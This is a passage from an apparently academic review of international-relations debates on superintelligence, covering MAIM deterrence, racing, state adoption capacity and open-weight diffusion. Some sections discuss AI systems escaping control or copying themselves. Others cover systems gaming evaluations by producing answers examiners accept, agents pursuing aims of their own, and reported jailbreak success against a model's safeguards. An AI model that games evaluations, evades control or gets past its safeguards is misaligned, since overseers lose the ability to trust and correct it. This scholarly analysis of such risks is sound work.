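Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. The first point is true, but a false alarm does more damage when government policy is to act on alarms. David Abecassis identifies a problem with the second point in *Refining MAIM* (2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. A state is supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but it needs the inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could threaten something else instead, such as assets unrelated to AI, but that is close to blackmail and the victim would probably resist.

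For now, poor security at most AI labs makes the spying easier, and Hendrycks and Khoja count this among the conditions that make MAIM possible. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, suggests that supporters of MAIM should therefore oppose the very highest level of cybersecurity for AI labs. But poor security fits badly with the nonproliferation part of the strategy. A lab could in principle keep out criminals and North Korea while remaining open to Chinese intelligence, but nobody has shown how to do this, and the lab would have trouble explaining it to customers.

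### Where the line is

Unlike a nuclear attack, progress toward superintelligence is a matter of degree. Wildeford and Delaney worry about *salami slicing*, in which a state moves forward in steps so small that none seems worth a war. MIRI adds that developers can't predict what their next model will be able to do. Training a model to program better may also make it better at AI research, and engineers can improve it further after training by connecting it to new tools.

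Hendrycks and Khoja reply that they do have a red line, the intelligence recursion, which they define as *fully* autonomous AI research. This definition excludes research in which people still do a small part of the work, even if AI greatly speeds it up. Suppose AI systems do 90% of the work in a research project almost instantly, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The project runs ten times faster. If the AI's share rises to 99%, it runs a hundred times faster. A shortage of computing power for experiments would hold real projects well below these speeds, but a state could still gain most of the advantage of a recursion without technically starting one.

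They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise red lines. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Laws that require people to act "reasonably" affect what people do even though the standard is imprecise. Governments could explain over time what worries them, and a rival would learn from early, limited sabotage that it had gone too far.

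Vague threats can deter. But everyone knows when a power grid has failed, and a court eventually decides what was reasonable. With AI research, the two governments could still disagree after the sabotage about whether anybody had crossed the line. A Chinese official who thought the lab was doing ordinary programming would see the sabotage as an unprovoked attack.

How much this matters depends on how fast a recursion would be. MIRI notes that some people think it could finish too quickly for anyone to identify it and respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time to argue before responding. MIRI proposes drawing the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centers, which are far easier to see. A threat against them would deter nearly all advanced AI development, which suits MIRI but would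 be very hard to persuade Washington or Beijing to accept.

### Whether sabotage buys enough time

Rehman and colleagues argue that a threat of sabotage gives a state little reason to give up its AI program. The state loses the program if it complies and also if it refuses and is sabotaged, so it may as well refuse and hope to avoid sabotage.

Suppose that, compared with stopping voluntarily, success would leave the racing state 20 better off and a failed attempt would leave it 5 worse off. If sabotage has a chance *q* of stopping the project, racing is worth 20(1 − *q*) − 5*q*, so the threat of sabotage works only if *q* is above 80%. If a failed attempt leaves the state no worse off than stopping, which is roughly what Rehman and colleagues suggest, the threat fails unless sabotage is certain to succeed.

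Sabotage probably can't reliably stop an AI project. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, likely affected only about 11% of the machines it could have hit. AI developers can also return to an earlier saved version of a model after sabotage. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had taken part in, sabotage slowed AI projects but never stopped one. Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about sabotage because advanced AI needs huge, hot data centers that are hard to put underground, and chips whose supply a powerful state could block for months or years.

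Their better answer is that the threat applies to the most dangerous methods, not to AI in general. A state that avoids a recursion keeps its AI industry, so it has something to lose. In the example, if sabotage would also destroy an ordinary AI industry worth 15, a state loses 20 when its attempt fails, and the threat works once *q* is above 50%. This largely answers the objection, but it requires both sides to know which methods count as dangerous, so the problem of red lines returns.

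Hendrycks and Khoja also say that a determined rival would have to spend heavily to protect its data centers, which would leave less for research, and that doing so would confirm its hostile intentions. The first point is sound, but the second overlooks the security dilemma, because a peaceful state would also protect its data centers after a threat to sabotage them.

### Who backs down

A saboteur must also consider retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might decide that attacking an American AI project was too dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja cite essentially the same policy to show that vague red lines work. But if the policy deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centers, and MAIM depends on the threat of those attacks being credible.

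Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He and his RAND colleagues fear that each side would watch the other with near-paranoid intensity, in what they call a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the race creates this danger and that MAIM reduces it by giving states small steps to take before large ones. They reject RAND's description of sabotage as coercive, arguing that the state seeking total dominance is the aggressor and the saboteur is defending itself. They expect governments to accept this view eventually, since MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930. Hendrycks and Khoja call their policy preemption, but most of it is prevention, which other governments are much less likely to accept as self-defense.

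Delaney estimated the probability that MAIM will happen, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If it does, he gives a 60% chance that China's attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and if they do, a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying the three gives MAIM about a 25% chance.

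The same figures also imply about a 17% chance of a continuing fight between two nuclear powers, based on a 42% chance that China attacks effectively and a 40% chance that the United States doesn't back down if that happens. The estimates are personal guesses, and Delaney admits that China is less likely to attack if it expects a fierce response. Still, anyone who recommends MAIM because it might produce a peaceful slowdown should also consider the chance of such a fight. Of all the objections, the replies answer the one about escalation least well, followed closely by the one about red lines.

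### The call for an American lead

Aschenbrenner started from similar beliefs about superintelligence but reached a very different conclusion. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31.

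He considers a safety treaty fanciful because either side could break it and win before the other caught up. He wants the United States and its allies to build a lead of about two years, protect it with much tighter security, and use some of it for safety, for instance by pausing for six months during an intelligence explosion. Once it was clear that China would lose, the United States would offer to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in China's affairs, in exchange for China accepting rules on safety and nonproliferation.

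A government with no lead would find it hard to slow down, so the idea of building a lead to allow time for safety work has some merit. Critics trained in international relations object that this idea conflates national security, the safety of one state, with international security, the stability of relations among states. A large American lead might improve the first but damage the second, because states that fear a dominant power tend to arm and look for allies, and sometimes attack.

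They also doubt that military superiority would let the United States set the rules for everyone else's AI. The country had no serious military rival in the 1990s, but it couldn't stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It later lost to a far poorer enemy in Afghanistan because it was never willing to use more than a fraction of its power there. Even the Gulf War left Saddam Hussein in office. Aschenbrenner could reply that superintelligence would make dominance so easy that a fraction of American power would be enough. That may be true, but it would make the American lead look even more threatening to Beijing.

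The proposed deal runs into the commitment problem at the worst time, when China is about to lose for good. Aschenbrenner partly recognizes this. He says he wants to avoid a last-ditch attempt at sabotage, and he warns in a footnote of a big incentive to disable an enemy's superintelligence clusters before the enemy pulls ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues made that incentive the center of their strategy.

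According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman used game theory to argue that a race to superintelligence defeats its own purpose because it raises the risks of great-power war and loss of control and undermines liberal democracy. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach checked the forecasts in Aschenbrenner's essay against later events and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, though a grand strategy depends mostly on the politics.

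### Resilience as the alternative

By 2026 the RAND critics were offering their own strategies. Under Mazarr's, which he calls "Resilient Equilibrium", the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programs and would work together on shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would prepare its society for trouble by strengthening cybersecurity, protecting infrastructure and improving disaster recovery.

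Frelinger and Mueller agree on resilience and add that the United States needs ways to counter rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. Jackson (2026) makes a more commercial case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He counts a country's gains from AI minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so the country that manages risk best could benefit more than one with slightly better models. Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) try to turn a polarized argument into work on concrete plans in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*.

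*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes going further than MAIM by putting computing power under an international organization and giving every participating nation the means to halt dangerous AI development anywhere. This would make it hard for one power to dominate, but each added state would be another that could act on a false alarm. If ten states each had an independent 2% chance of doing so in a given year, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one did.

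Mistakenly investing in resilience does less harm than mistaken sabotage, because the country still has better cybersecurity if the alarm was false. Mazarr's approach depends heavily on AI progress being gradual, as he expects. He concedes that crossing a single profound threshold could change the situation, and his promise not to attack would then be hardest to keep.

### An AI that nobody controls

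Mazarr's plan would commit the United States not to attack even if American intelligence learned that a Chinese lab was about to start recursive self-improvement and that the lab's own engineers doubted they could control the result. He acknowledges that some loss-of-control events could be profoundly dangerous, but his plan includes alignment and control only as the last item in a list of resilience measures. Frelinger and Mueller say explicitly that they are not trying to restrict the pace of progress. Resilience is a good answer to an escaped system that does limited damage, but not to one that does more damage than a country can withstand.

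Some of the critics' arguments fail if the danger is that nobody can control a superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that superintelligence means world domination, partly because China could steal an American system and so stay competitive. Theft would help restore the balance between the two countries, but it would also create a second copy of a system that nobody can control.

Hendrycks and his coauthors take the problem more seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that even a country's allies would have reason to fear its recursion, because losing control would threaten them too. But a rival's threat of sabotage is a poor way to persuade a developer that its AI is unsafe. Suppose success is worth 10 to the developer and −5 to the rival, loss of control is worth −100 to both, and no project is worth 0. The developer should stop if the chance of losing control is above 1 in 11,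 or about 9%. If its engineers say 5% and the rival says 20%, it will go ahead and discount the rival's warning, because the rival would want the project stopped even if the risk were zero.

The two governments need evidence about the AI system that both can believe, and deterrence theory is not a method for producing it. Sabotage could make loss of control more likely if the developer moved to a hidden site with fewer outside testers or rushed to make up the lost time. Sabotage would also come too late if the system had already copied itself elsewhere.

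Delaney reasons that the value of a joint slowdown depends on how much the extra time improves the chance of solving alignment, but he doesn't estimate that improvement. Few people would accept a serious risk of nuclear war to gain six months if that time raised the chance from 50% to 51%, but many might if it raised the chance to 80%.

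## State capacity: how a lead in AI becomes power

Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks want very different policies, but both expect that the country with the best AI could soon become much more powerful than its rivals. Many IR scholars would question how soon this could happen. A new technology has to reach factories, ministries and regiments before it changes what a country can do, and some countries manage this much better than others. *State capacity* is a state's ability to turn resources, including technology, into results. *Adoption capacity* is the part of that ability that involves taking up new technology.

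### Money and admirals

Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory explains who adopts a military innovation by its financial cost and its organizational difficulty. The financial cost depends on the price of each unit and on whether civilian industry already makes something similar. The organizational difficulty depends on how far an armed force must change what it sees as its main job, and on whose status suffers. Cheap innovations that don't threaten anyone's status spread quickly. Expensive ones stay with rich states, and disruptive ones can favor newer forces that have less to lose.

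*Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* focuses on the British navy's misuse of the aircraft carrier, but it also covers countries that later tried to copy carriers. The Soviet Union tried for decades to adopt carrier warfare and failed. By 2018, China's navy had worked on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent. Both countries knew what carriers were for, but found it hard to launch and recover aircraft while coordinating with the rest of the fleet.

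Every country in Europe had railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-19th century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. Other armies then copied Prussia's organization and caught up.

The cases are persuasive, but using an organization's culture to explain a failure risks circular reasoning. Horowitz admits that it can be hard to tell whether an organization is able to adopt something until it has tried.

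For AI, the theory implies that armed forces will first adopt the uses that threaten nobody's career. Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone video, was an easy case. The US Air Force, which fighter pilots dominate, was more hesitant about pilotless aircraft. The American military also declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could land itself on a carrier.

### A country full of engineers

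Jeffrey Ding, who wrote about strategic assets with Dafoe, applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). A *general-purpose technology*, such as electricity or the computer, keeps improving and has uses in most industries. Ding argues that countries rise by spreading such a technology across the economy, which takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers who know how to use it. Many other writers think countries rise by dominating the newest industries.

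In the late 19th century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and had excellent chemists, but the United States pulled ahead of Britain as the leading economy. Ding attributes much of this to machine tools and interchangeable parts, which spread through American industry from guns to sewing machines and bicycles. American technical schools trained many mechanical engineers, and common standards let them use their skills at different firms.

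Ding finds the same pattern in Britain's earlier rise and in Japan's failure to overtake the United States in the late 20th century, despite Japan's strength in consumer electronics and memory chips. Ding also compares countries statistically and finds that those with broader training in software engineering made more use of computers. Ding concludes that the United States is currently better placed than China to develop the skills that AI requires.

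Three industrial revolutions are a small sample, and the United States also had a huge domestic market and plenty of coal and iron. More importantly, none of these earlier technologies could help install itself, for example by training workers to use it.

### Cheap prediction and scarce judgment

In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), the economist Goldfarb and the political scientist Lindsay gave another reason to expect people to remain the bottleneck. They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a missile launcher. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. They expected good data and human judgment to become more valuable as machines made prediction easier, just as people buy more butter when bread becomes cheaper.

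Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a vehicle is a launcher and a 5% chance that it is a bus. If destroying a launcher is worth 10 and destroying a bus is worth −100, firing is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. If destroying a bus is worth −300, firing is worth −5.5. The commander can't learn which value is right from more photographs. But if the model becomes 99% sure, firing is worth 6.9 even if destroying a bus is worth −300, so the commander's choice no longer depends on which value is right. Better prediction can therefore reduce the need for judgment in each decision, so Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument depends partly on AI creating many more decisions.

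Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022), in *Prediction and Judgment*, argued that war often lacks both the data and the clear judgment that commercial AI relies on. An enemy also has good reason to make this worse by feeding a system false data or changing the problem it has learned to solve. Goldfarb and Lindsay expected machines to take over where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics, and people to keep their advantage in strategy and command, where neither is true. A clear goal combined with poor data is dangerous, because a weapon may have a precisely defined target but fail to recognize it.

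Goldfarb and Lindsay's claim that AI makes junior staff more important looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2020. They thought people could automate judgment only by defining in advance exactly when to take each action. An officer can now tell an AI agent to keep a brigade supplied and stay off the roads near a hospital, and the agent can plan the deliveries and make sensible choices about cases the officer never mentioned. Much of a junior officer's work consists of such choices.

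The argument about data is more convincing. However well an agent plans, it can't send shells from an empty depot whose commander has lied about the stock. Somebody also has to check whether the agent's choices are the ones the officer would have made, which is hard if it makes thousands a day. Project Glasswing similarly ran short of people to check and repair flaws, even though its defenders had far better data than any army has in battle.

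Lindsay (2024) acknowledged in *The More Dismal Science* that drones and automation were already changing operations in Ukraine and the Levant, but pointed out that the gunpowder and aviation revolutions had required much more than new weapons.

### From AGI to power

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), by Jacob Stokes, extends these doubts to AGI. Stokes assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate the other by building it. To do so, a country would need AGI that could do particular valuable jobs at a lower cost than the alternatives. The study lists five mechanisms that could then shift power between the two countries, including large-scale misalignment or loss of control.

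The *economic* mechanism is faster growth and greater productive capacity. A richer country can afford more of everything, including weapons, but only after the growth has happened. Even if AGI can design a better factory, building and running it still requires steel, electricity and permits.

The *informational* mechanism is influence over what people around the world read and believe. If most people in a country get their news, schooling and medical advice from a foreign AI system, the system's owners gain a kind of influence that no broadcaster has had. Other governments may refuse to become so dependent, which is presumably why CNAS wants the United States to offer them AGI that is compatible with democracy and doesn't needlessly limit their choices.

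Most people expect a lead in AI to become power through new *military* capabilities. These face the obstacles Horowitz describes, since an army has to buy a new weapon, train with it and reorganize around it before the weapon helps it win battles.

The *political* mechanism can make a country weaker. If AGI puts millions of people out of work, the country that invented it may be too divided at home to use its new power abroad, and could in principle lose influence as a result. CNAS recommends programs to cushion these effects.

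Two of the study's other recommendations show how unsettled it is whether a country can recover from coming second. The study recommends that Washington prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense if recovery is possible. It also recommends an exercise to test when the United States might intervene to stop China from getting AGI, which matters most if the country that comes second can't catch up.

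### When AI does the adopting

Most of the obstacles described so far are shortages of skilled people or resistance to change. Economists at RAND have contrasted a "Tool World", where AI only helps human workers, with an "Agent World", where AI does tasks on its own at least as well as people and can copy itself. In the second world, a ministry that lacks programmers could rent ten thousand AI agents by the hour to rewrite its old software, draft new procedures and teach its staff. The AI would then supply the broad base of engineering skill that Ding considers decisive. Agents would have more trouble overcoming resistance to change, for example from admirals who want to keep their battleships.

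If AI speeds up its own adoption, inventing a model first could matter more than adopting it well. Suppose country A builds a powerful model and needs 36 months to adopt it throughout its armed forces. Country B gets an equally good model four months later but adopts it in 12 months, so B is ready after 16 months, 20 months before A. If AI makes adoption ten times faster in both countries, A is ready after 3.6 months and B after 4 + 1.2 = 5.2 months. In this example, A is ready first only if adoption becomes more than six times faster in both countries.

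Some writers go further and expect a lead to grow by itself. In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner expected that automated research and robot factories could push economic growth into the tens of percent a year, and that the leader's economy would far outgrow its rivals' within a decade. If two economies start at the same size and one grows 30% a year while the other grows 3%, the first will be about ten times as large after a decade.

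*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers whether the leader could come to dominate this way without attacking anyone. One of its arguments is that accelerating growth widens the leader's advantage even if the follower goes through exactly the same growth one year later. If both grow at a steady 10% a year, the leader is always 10% larger. If annual growth rises from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%, the leader's advantage also rises to 80%. The post sets aside the possibility that other countries would attack to prevent this, which security scholars would consider a large omission.

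### A model of a lasting lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a RAND study, is the most careful treatment of the opposing view. It models a leader and a follower, where the leader starts with better AI, wider deployment and more hardware. Copying and obsolescence shrink these advantages, but the advantages can also reinforce each other, because better AI is easier to deploy and wide deployment produces experience that improves the AI.

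If hardware is plentiful, the gap between leader and follower grows when *βρ* is greater than *ab*. Here *ρ* is how strongly better technology speeds up deployment, *β* is how strongly deployment improves technology, and *a* and *b* are the rates at which the leads in technology and deployment would otherwise shrink. Suppose *a* and *b* are both 0.2, so *ab* is 0.04. The follower catches up if *β* and *ρ* are both 0.1, because *βρ* is then only 0.01. If both are 0.9, *βρ* is 0.81 and the gap keeps widening, even though neither lead would last without the other.

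When chips are scarce, the leader can use its extra income to buy more of them than the follower can afford, so a shortage can help the leader stay ahead.

Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different parameter values. The gap between leader and follower closed in only about a fifth of them. Depending on the assumptions, between 39% and 62% ended with the leader at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. Of these extreme cases, 96% involved AI that improved itself. Lengthening the leader's head start from three months to two years barely changed how often the gap closed, but it made extreme gaps more common.

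These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not forecasts. The setting that determines whether AI improves itself was equally likely to take any value between −0.3 and 0.5. AI improves itself at any value above zero, so about five in eight simulations began with self-improvement built in. Sytsma also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that countries can deploy it reliably. In the simulations where the gap grew without becoming extreme, the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

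Sytsma simulated late intervention by letting the follower's side restrict the leader's chips and infrastructure once the leader was five times as rich. Medium-strength restrictions prevented a hundredfold gap in 68% of the cases without AI self-improvement, but only 6% of the cases with it. A government that plans to wait and see is therefore betting that AI won't improve itself much faster in one country than knowledge leaks to others.

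### How far behind the followers are

So far, knowledge has spread quickly. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On December 3, 2026, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several major open-weight models since 2024 were about two to six months behind when they came out, including Llama 3.1 at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130. The leaders have not widened the gap in that time.

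Other measures give similar results. In May, the research group Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones in general capability by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can handle, so closed models could manage tasks about 1.7 times as long as open ones could. Mozilla promotes open software, but its figure is close to Epoch AI's.

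The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry measured GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute had estimated that the model's predecessor was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

There are three reasons not to rely too heavily on these figures. If progress accelerates, a steady four-month lag can hide a growing difference in ability, as in the example of the two economies. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and a burst of self-improvement would probably begin with those models. And a country that downloads a model still needs enough chips to run thousands of copies of it.

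Military adoption is harder to measure because armed forces keep much of it secret and can buy a system without changing how they fight. The carrier cases and Ukraine suggest that a difficult change can take decades in some circumstances, but that an army under attack can change much faster. A lead of a few months in models is small compared with differences of years in adoption. For now the evidence favors Horowitz and Ding, but that would change if AI agents made adoption several times faster.

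### What first place is worth

If followers can copy a leader within months, being first is worth less, and countries have less reason to take risks to get there. Suppose skipping safety tests raises a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points but adds a 2% chance of a disaster valued at −100, an expected loss of 2. If being first is worth 10 a year and the lead lasts four months, the prize is worth about 3.3. The expected gain from skipping the tests is then about 0.7, less than the expected loss, so the country should do the tests. If the lead compounds and the prize is worth 50, the expected gain is 10 and skipping the tests looks worthwhile. Security experts are split on whether AI will concentrate power, so governments can find credible support for either estimate of the prize.

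*International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that AGI would be less militarily revolutionary than people expect. Policymakers who agree should have limited reason to rush or keep secrets, and preventive war over AGI should be unlikely. But a government that expects a lead to compound will race even if that expectation is wrong.

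Fast diffusion also has dangers. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported that Z.ai's model could build complete cyberattacks on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the same ability in Claude Mythos Preview. In their simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but anyone can download the model and check their findings.

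Diffusion also makes it harder for a leader to slow down alone. With a rival 93 days behind, a leader that took Aschenbrenner's six-month pause for safety work would lose its lead about halfway through.

A government that believes adoption decides who gains power may also shift from racing to invent AI to racing to use it. To avoid repeating the British navy's mistake with carriers, it would put AI agents into its supply system, military planning and tax office as fast as it could. If those agents had aims of their own, the country best at adopting them would have given them the most access.

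## Why the field treats AI as a tool of states

Most of the theories described so far have no place for an AI agent with aims of its own, because they rest on two working assumptions. *State-centrism* treats states as the actors that matter and explains events by their interests and power. The *tool framing* treats AI as an instrument whose effects depend on who holds it. Both assumptions are simplifications, and few scholars would defend either as literally true.

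State-centrism has served the field well. Hundreds of ministers, admirals and newspaper owners influenced the naval race between Britain and Germany, but Jervis could explain much of it as the result of two states fearing each other. State-centrism is strongest in realism, the school of IR that explains world politics through competition between states for power and security. Arsenault's *Review* (2023) of a book on AI and IR theory notes that some realists regard states as "nearly exclusive" actors.

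The tool framing also suited nuclear weapons, which were the field's main subject for decades. These weapons have no aims of their own, so a strategist can analyze what governments want and what weapons they have without treating the weapons as actors.

### Three dangers and a missing one

If only people and states have aims, an AI system can cause a disaster in three ways. Somebody may use it to do harm, a state may fear what a rival will do with it and react, or the system may break. The field's remedies are to keep the technology away from terrorists, deter or reassure the rival, and test the system properly. A system that works well but pursues something nobody asked for fits none of these categories, so people tend to treat it as broken.

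This can affect what a government concludes from evidence. Suppose analysts find an intruder in the computers that run a power grid. They think there is a 60% chance that criminals are responsible and a 40% chance that a rival state is. Then they learn that the intruder has stolen only computing power, which they would expect in 5% of criminal intrusions and 10% of state ones. They now think there is a 57% chance that the rival state did it.

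If the analysts had also started with a 5% chance that an AI system was acting on its own, and expected such a system to behave this way 80% of the time, that would now be the most likely explanation, at 38%, compared with 36% for the rival state. These numbers are invented, but in any such analysis, evidence cannot raise the probability of an explanation the analysts never listed. In this example, the omission leads them to blame a foreign government.

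### The framing in the literature

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps defines AGI as a system capable of autonomous reasoning, learning and planning in many fields, and calls it "not an artificial person but a general-purpose engine of prediction and planning". The risks she discusses follow from the second description. One is hallucination, in which a model states something false. She suggests that armed forces test their systems early and agree on how to respond to known faults, much as they keep maintenance records for aircraft. She uses "misaligned" to describe companies whose actions could set off an escalation that no government planned.

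Fearon says he has no "considered views" on AI systems with aims of their own, one of the five AGI problems that Mitre and Predd listed. Admitting this is more honest than guessing confidently. But he also judges which effects of AGI are the most worrying, and chooses the spread of weapons of mass destruction to small groups and "mass subversion", meaning influence campaigns that destroy people's trust in government and each other. Because he sets aside AI systems with aims of their own, which are one of the main candidates, governments cannot use his ranking to judge how worrying they are compared with the other effects.

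Fearon also uses the word "escape" differently from AI safety researchers. He worries that people could get unregulated access to AGI and invent malicious uses for it, whereas safety researchers normally mean that a system gets out of its developers' control. Two officials could therefore agree that preventing escape is urgent but fund entirely different work.

Brundage is the exception. He writes that training by trial and error gives AI systems incentives that don't always match human interests. For example, some systems given a programming problem produce what they expect people to accept as a solution instead of solving it. In his view, the strongest argument for a system's safety used to be that it was too weak to do much harm even if it tried, and he expected that argument to stop holding soon.

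Reviews of the wider literature find much the same thing as this one collection. *AI Technologies and International Relations*, a 2024 survey by Ingvild Bode, an IR professor at the University of Southern Denmark, identifies four main themes: the balance of power, disinformation, governance and ethics. Scholars of the balance of power ask whether leadership in AI will make a state stronger and whether competition for it will make the world less stable. Disinformation researchers mainly study campaigns by foreign governments, especially Russia's, though some admit that the effects are often nearly impossible to measure. Governance scholars study how to regulate AI and why international rules remain vague. Research on ethics comes closest to questioning the framing of AI as a tool, because it examines which decisions people may hand to machines and what happens to human choice when they do.

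Bode finds that strategic studies mostly adds AI to existing concepts and sees little need for new ones. The field draws on two views of technology. In the *instrumental* view, technologies are neutral tools that states use for their own ends. In the *determinist* view, technology develops by its own logic and people can only adapt. The determinist view treats technology as a general force, though it sounds more open to the possibility of dangerous AI. Neither view accounts for a particular AI system choosing between two courses of action.

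The 2024 forum in *International Studies Review* shows the same pattern. Its introduction, Baele and Bukhari's *Charting AI IR*, mentions a survey of 480 AI researchers, more than a third of whom found it plausible that AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. It then divides IR research on AI into work on war, international law and norms, and strategy. In nearly all the work it describes, the danger begins with what people or states do with AI. Baele and Bukhari conclude that AI seems to sharpen existing rivalries more than it upsets the international system.

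Stephane Baele's own essay in the forum lists four uses for deepfakes: dividing a rival society, stirring up support for war at home, misleading a rival about military strength, and blackmailing individuals. Baele describes a simulation in which a rogue group used faked evidence to bring the United States and China to the brink of war. This is useful work on a real danger, and in every scenario someone with a motive is using the deepfakes.

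The field treats AI as a tool of states partly because many scholars deliberately limit themselves to narrow AI, as Horowitz did. In *Security Politics and Artificial Intelligence*, Bahcecik reviewed a selection of articles and found that most authors were cautious about predicting the effects of AGI and often discussed only existing applications. But some also used the distinction between narrow and general AI to portray critics as alarmists and their own approach as the sane one. This can turn a reasonable limit on one article's scope into a judgment about which dangers deserve serious discussion.

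The book that Arsenault reviewed, by Bhaso Ndzendze and Tshilidzi Marwala, makes the same distinction. Ndzendze and Marwala measure the AI balance of power by countries' innovation scores, patents and technology exports, so an AI system counts only as something a country owns. Arsenault criticizes them for not asking whether nonhuman agency could eventually challenge the assumption that states are the main actors, a question the IR scholar Ryan Kiggins had already raised. But she agrees with them that AI could not act beyond its programmed instructions and so had no agency. That view was common in 2023, but it poorly describes agents that can now plan and carry out a day's work on their own.

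The study of cyber conflict also started from a narrow view. In the forum, Christopher Whyte, Scott Cuomo and Benjamin Jensen recall that early experts thought of cyber threats mainly as attacks on computer networks, and that few recognized the danger of online propaganda until after Russia's campaign against the American political process in 2014–16. The early view had been useful for setting up institutions such as US Cyber Command, which then had reason to keep it.

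### Misuse, accidents and structure

Most discussion of the dangers of AI in 2019 divided them into misuse and *accidents*, in which AI systems behave in ways nobody intended. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, such as the terrorist who launched the drone or the engineer who missed the fault. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added *structural risk*, which comes from the incentives and pressures that AI creates, or that shape how people build it.

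They use the railways of 1914 as an example. According to one interpretation of the First World War, European armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. The trains ran as their designers intended and nobody misused them, but they still made it harder for frightened governments to wait. Historians still disagree about how much this mattered.

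Structural pressure can also cause what looks like an ordinary accident. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, though commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

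A risk is structural if it would not fall much when one person behaved differently. Arresting a terrorist stops that terrorist's plot, but if one careful engineer at Uber had resigned, somebody else would have faced the same pressure. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risks to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Regulators and courts can change such incentives for everyone in a country at once, but nobody has that authority between countries. This is why Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted social scientists and historians to join a discussion that engineers and ethicists had dominated.

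The structural category gave IR scholars an obvious way to contribute, since the security dilemma is a structural risk. It was less useful for the problem of AI systems with aims of their own. By Zwetsloot and Dafoe's definition, such a system's behavior counts as an accident because nobody intended it. The remedies they describe for accidents are systems that people can understand and that don't fail badly in new circumstances, and engineers who are more patient, competent or cautious. Those all help, but a system that has learned to produce answers its examiners will accept, as in Brundage's programming example, may mislead them, which crash investigators don't have to worry about with a wrecked car.

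AI safety researchers dispute the categories as well. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one side argues that a catastrophe caused by negligence is not an accident, even if nobody wanted it. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, and that "structural" is the word that suggests nobody in particular was at fault. The choice of label affects policy, and a company that knowingly releases an unreliable system would probably prefer to call the result structural to avoid blame.

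### Why scholars keep the assumptions

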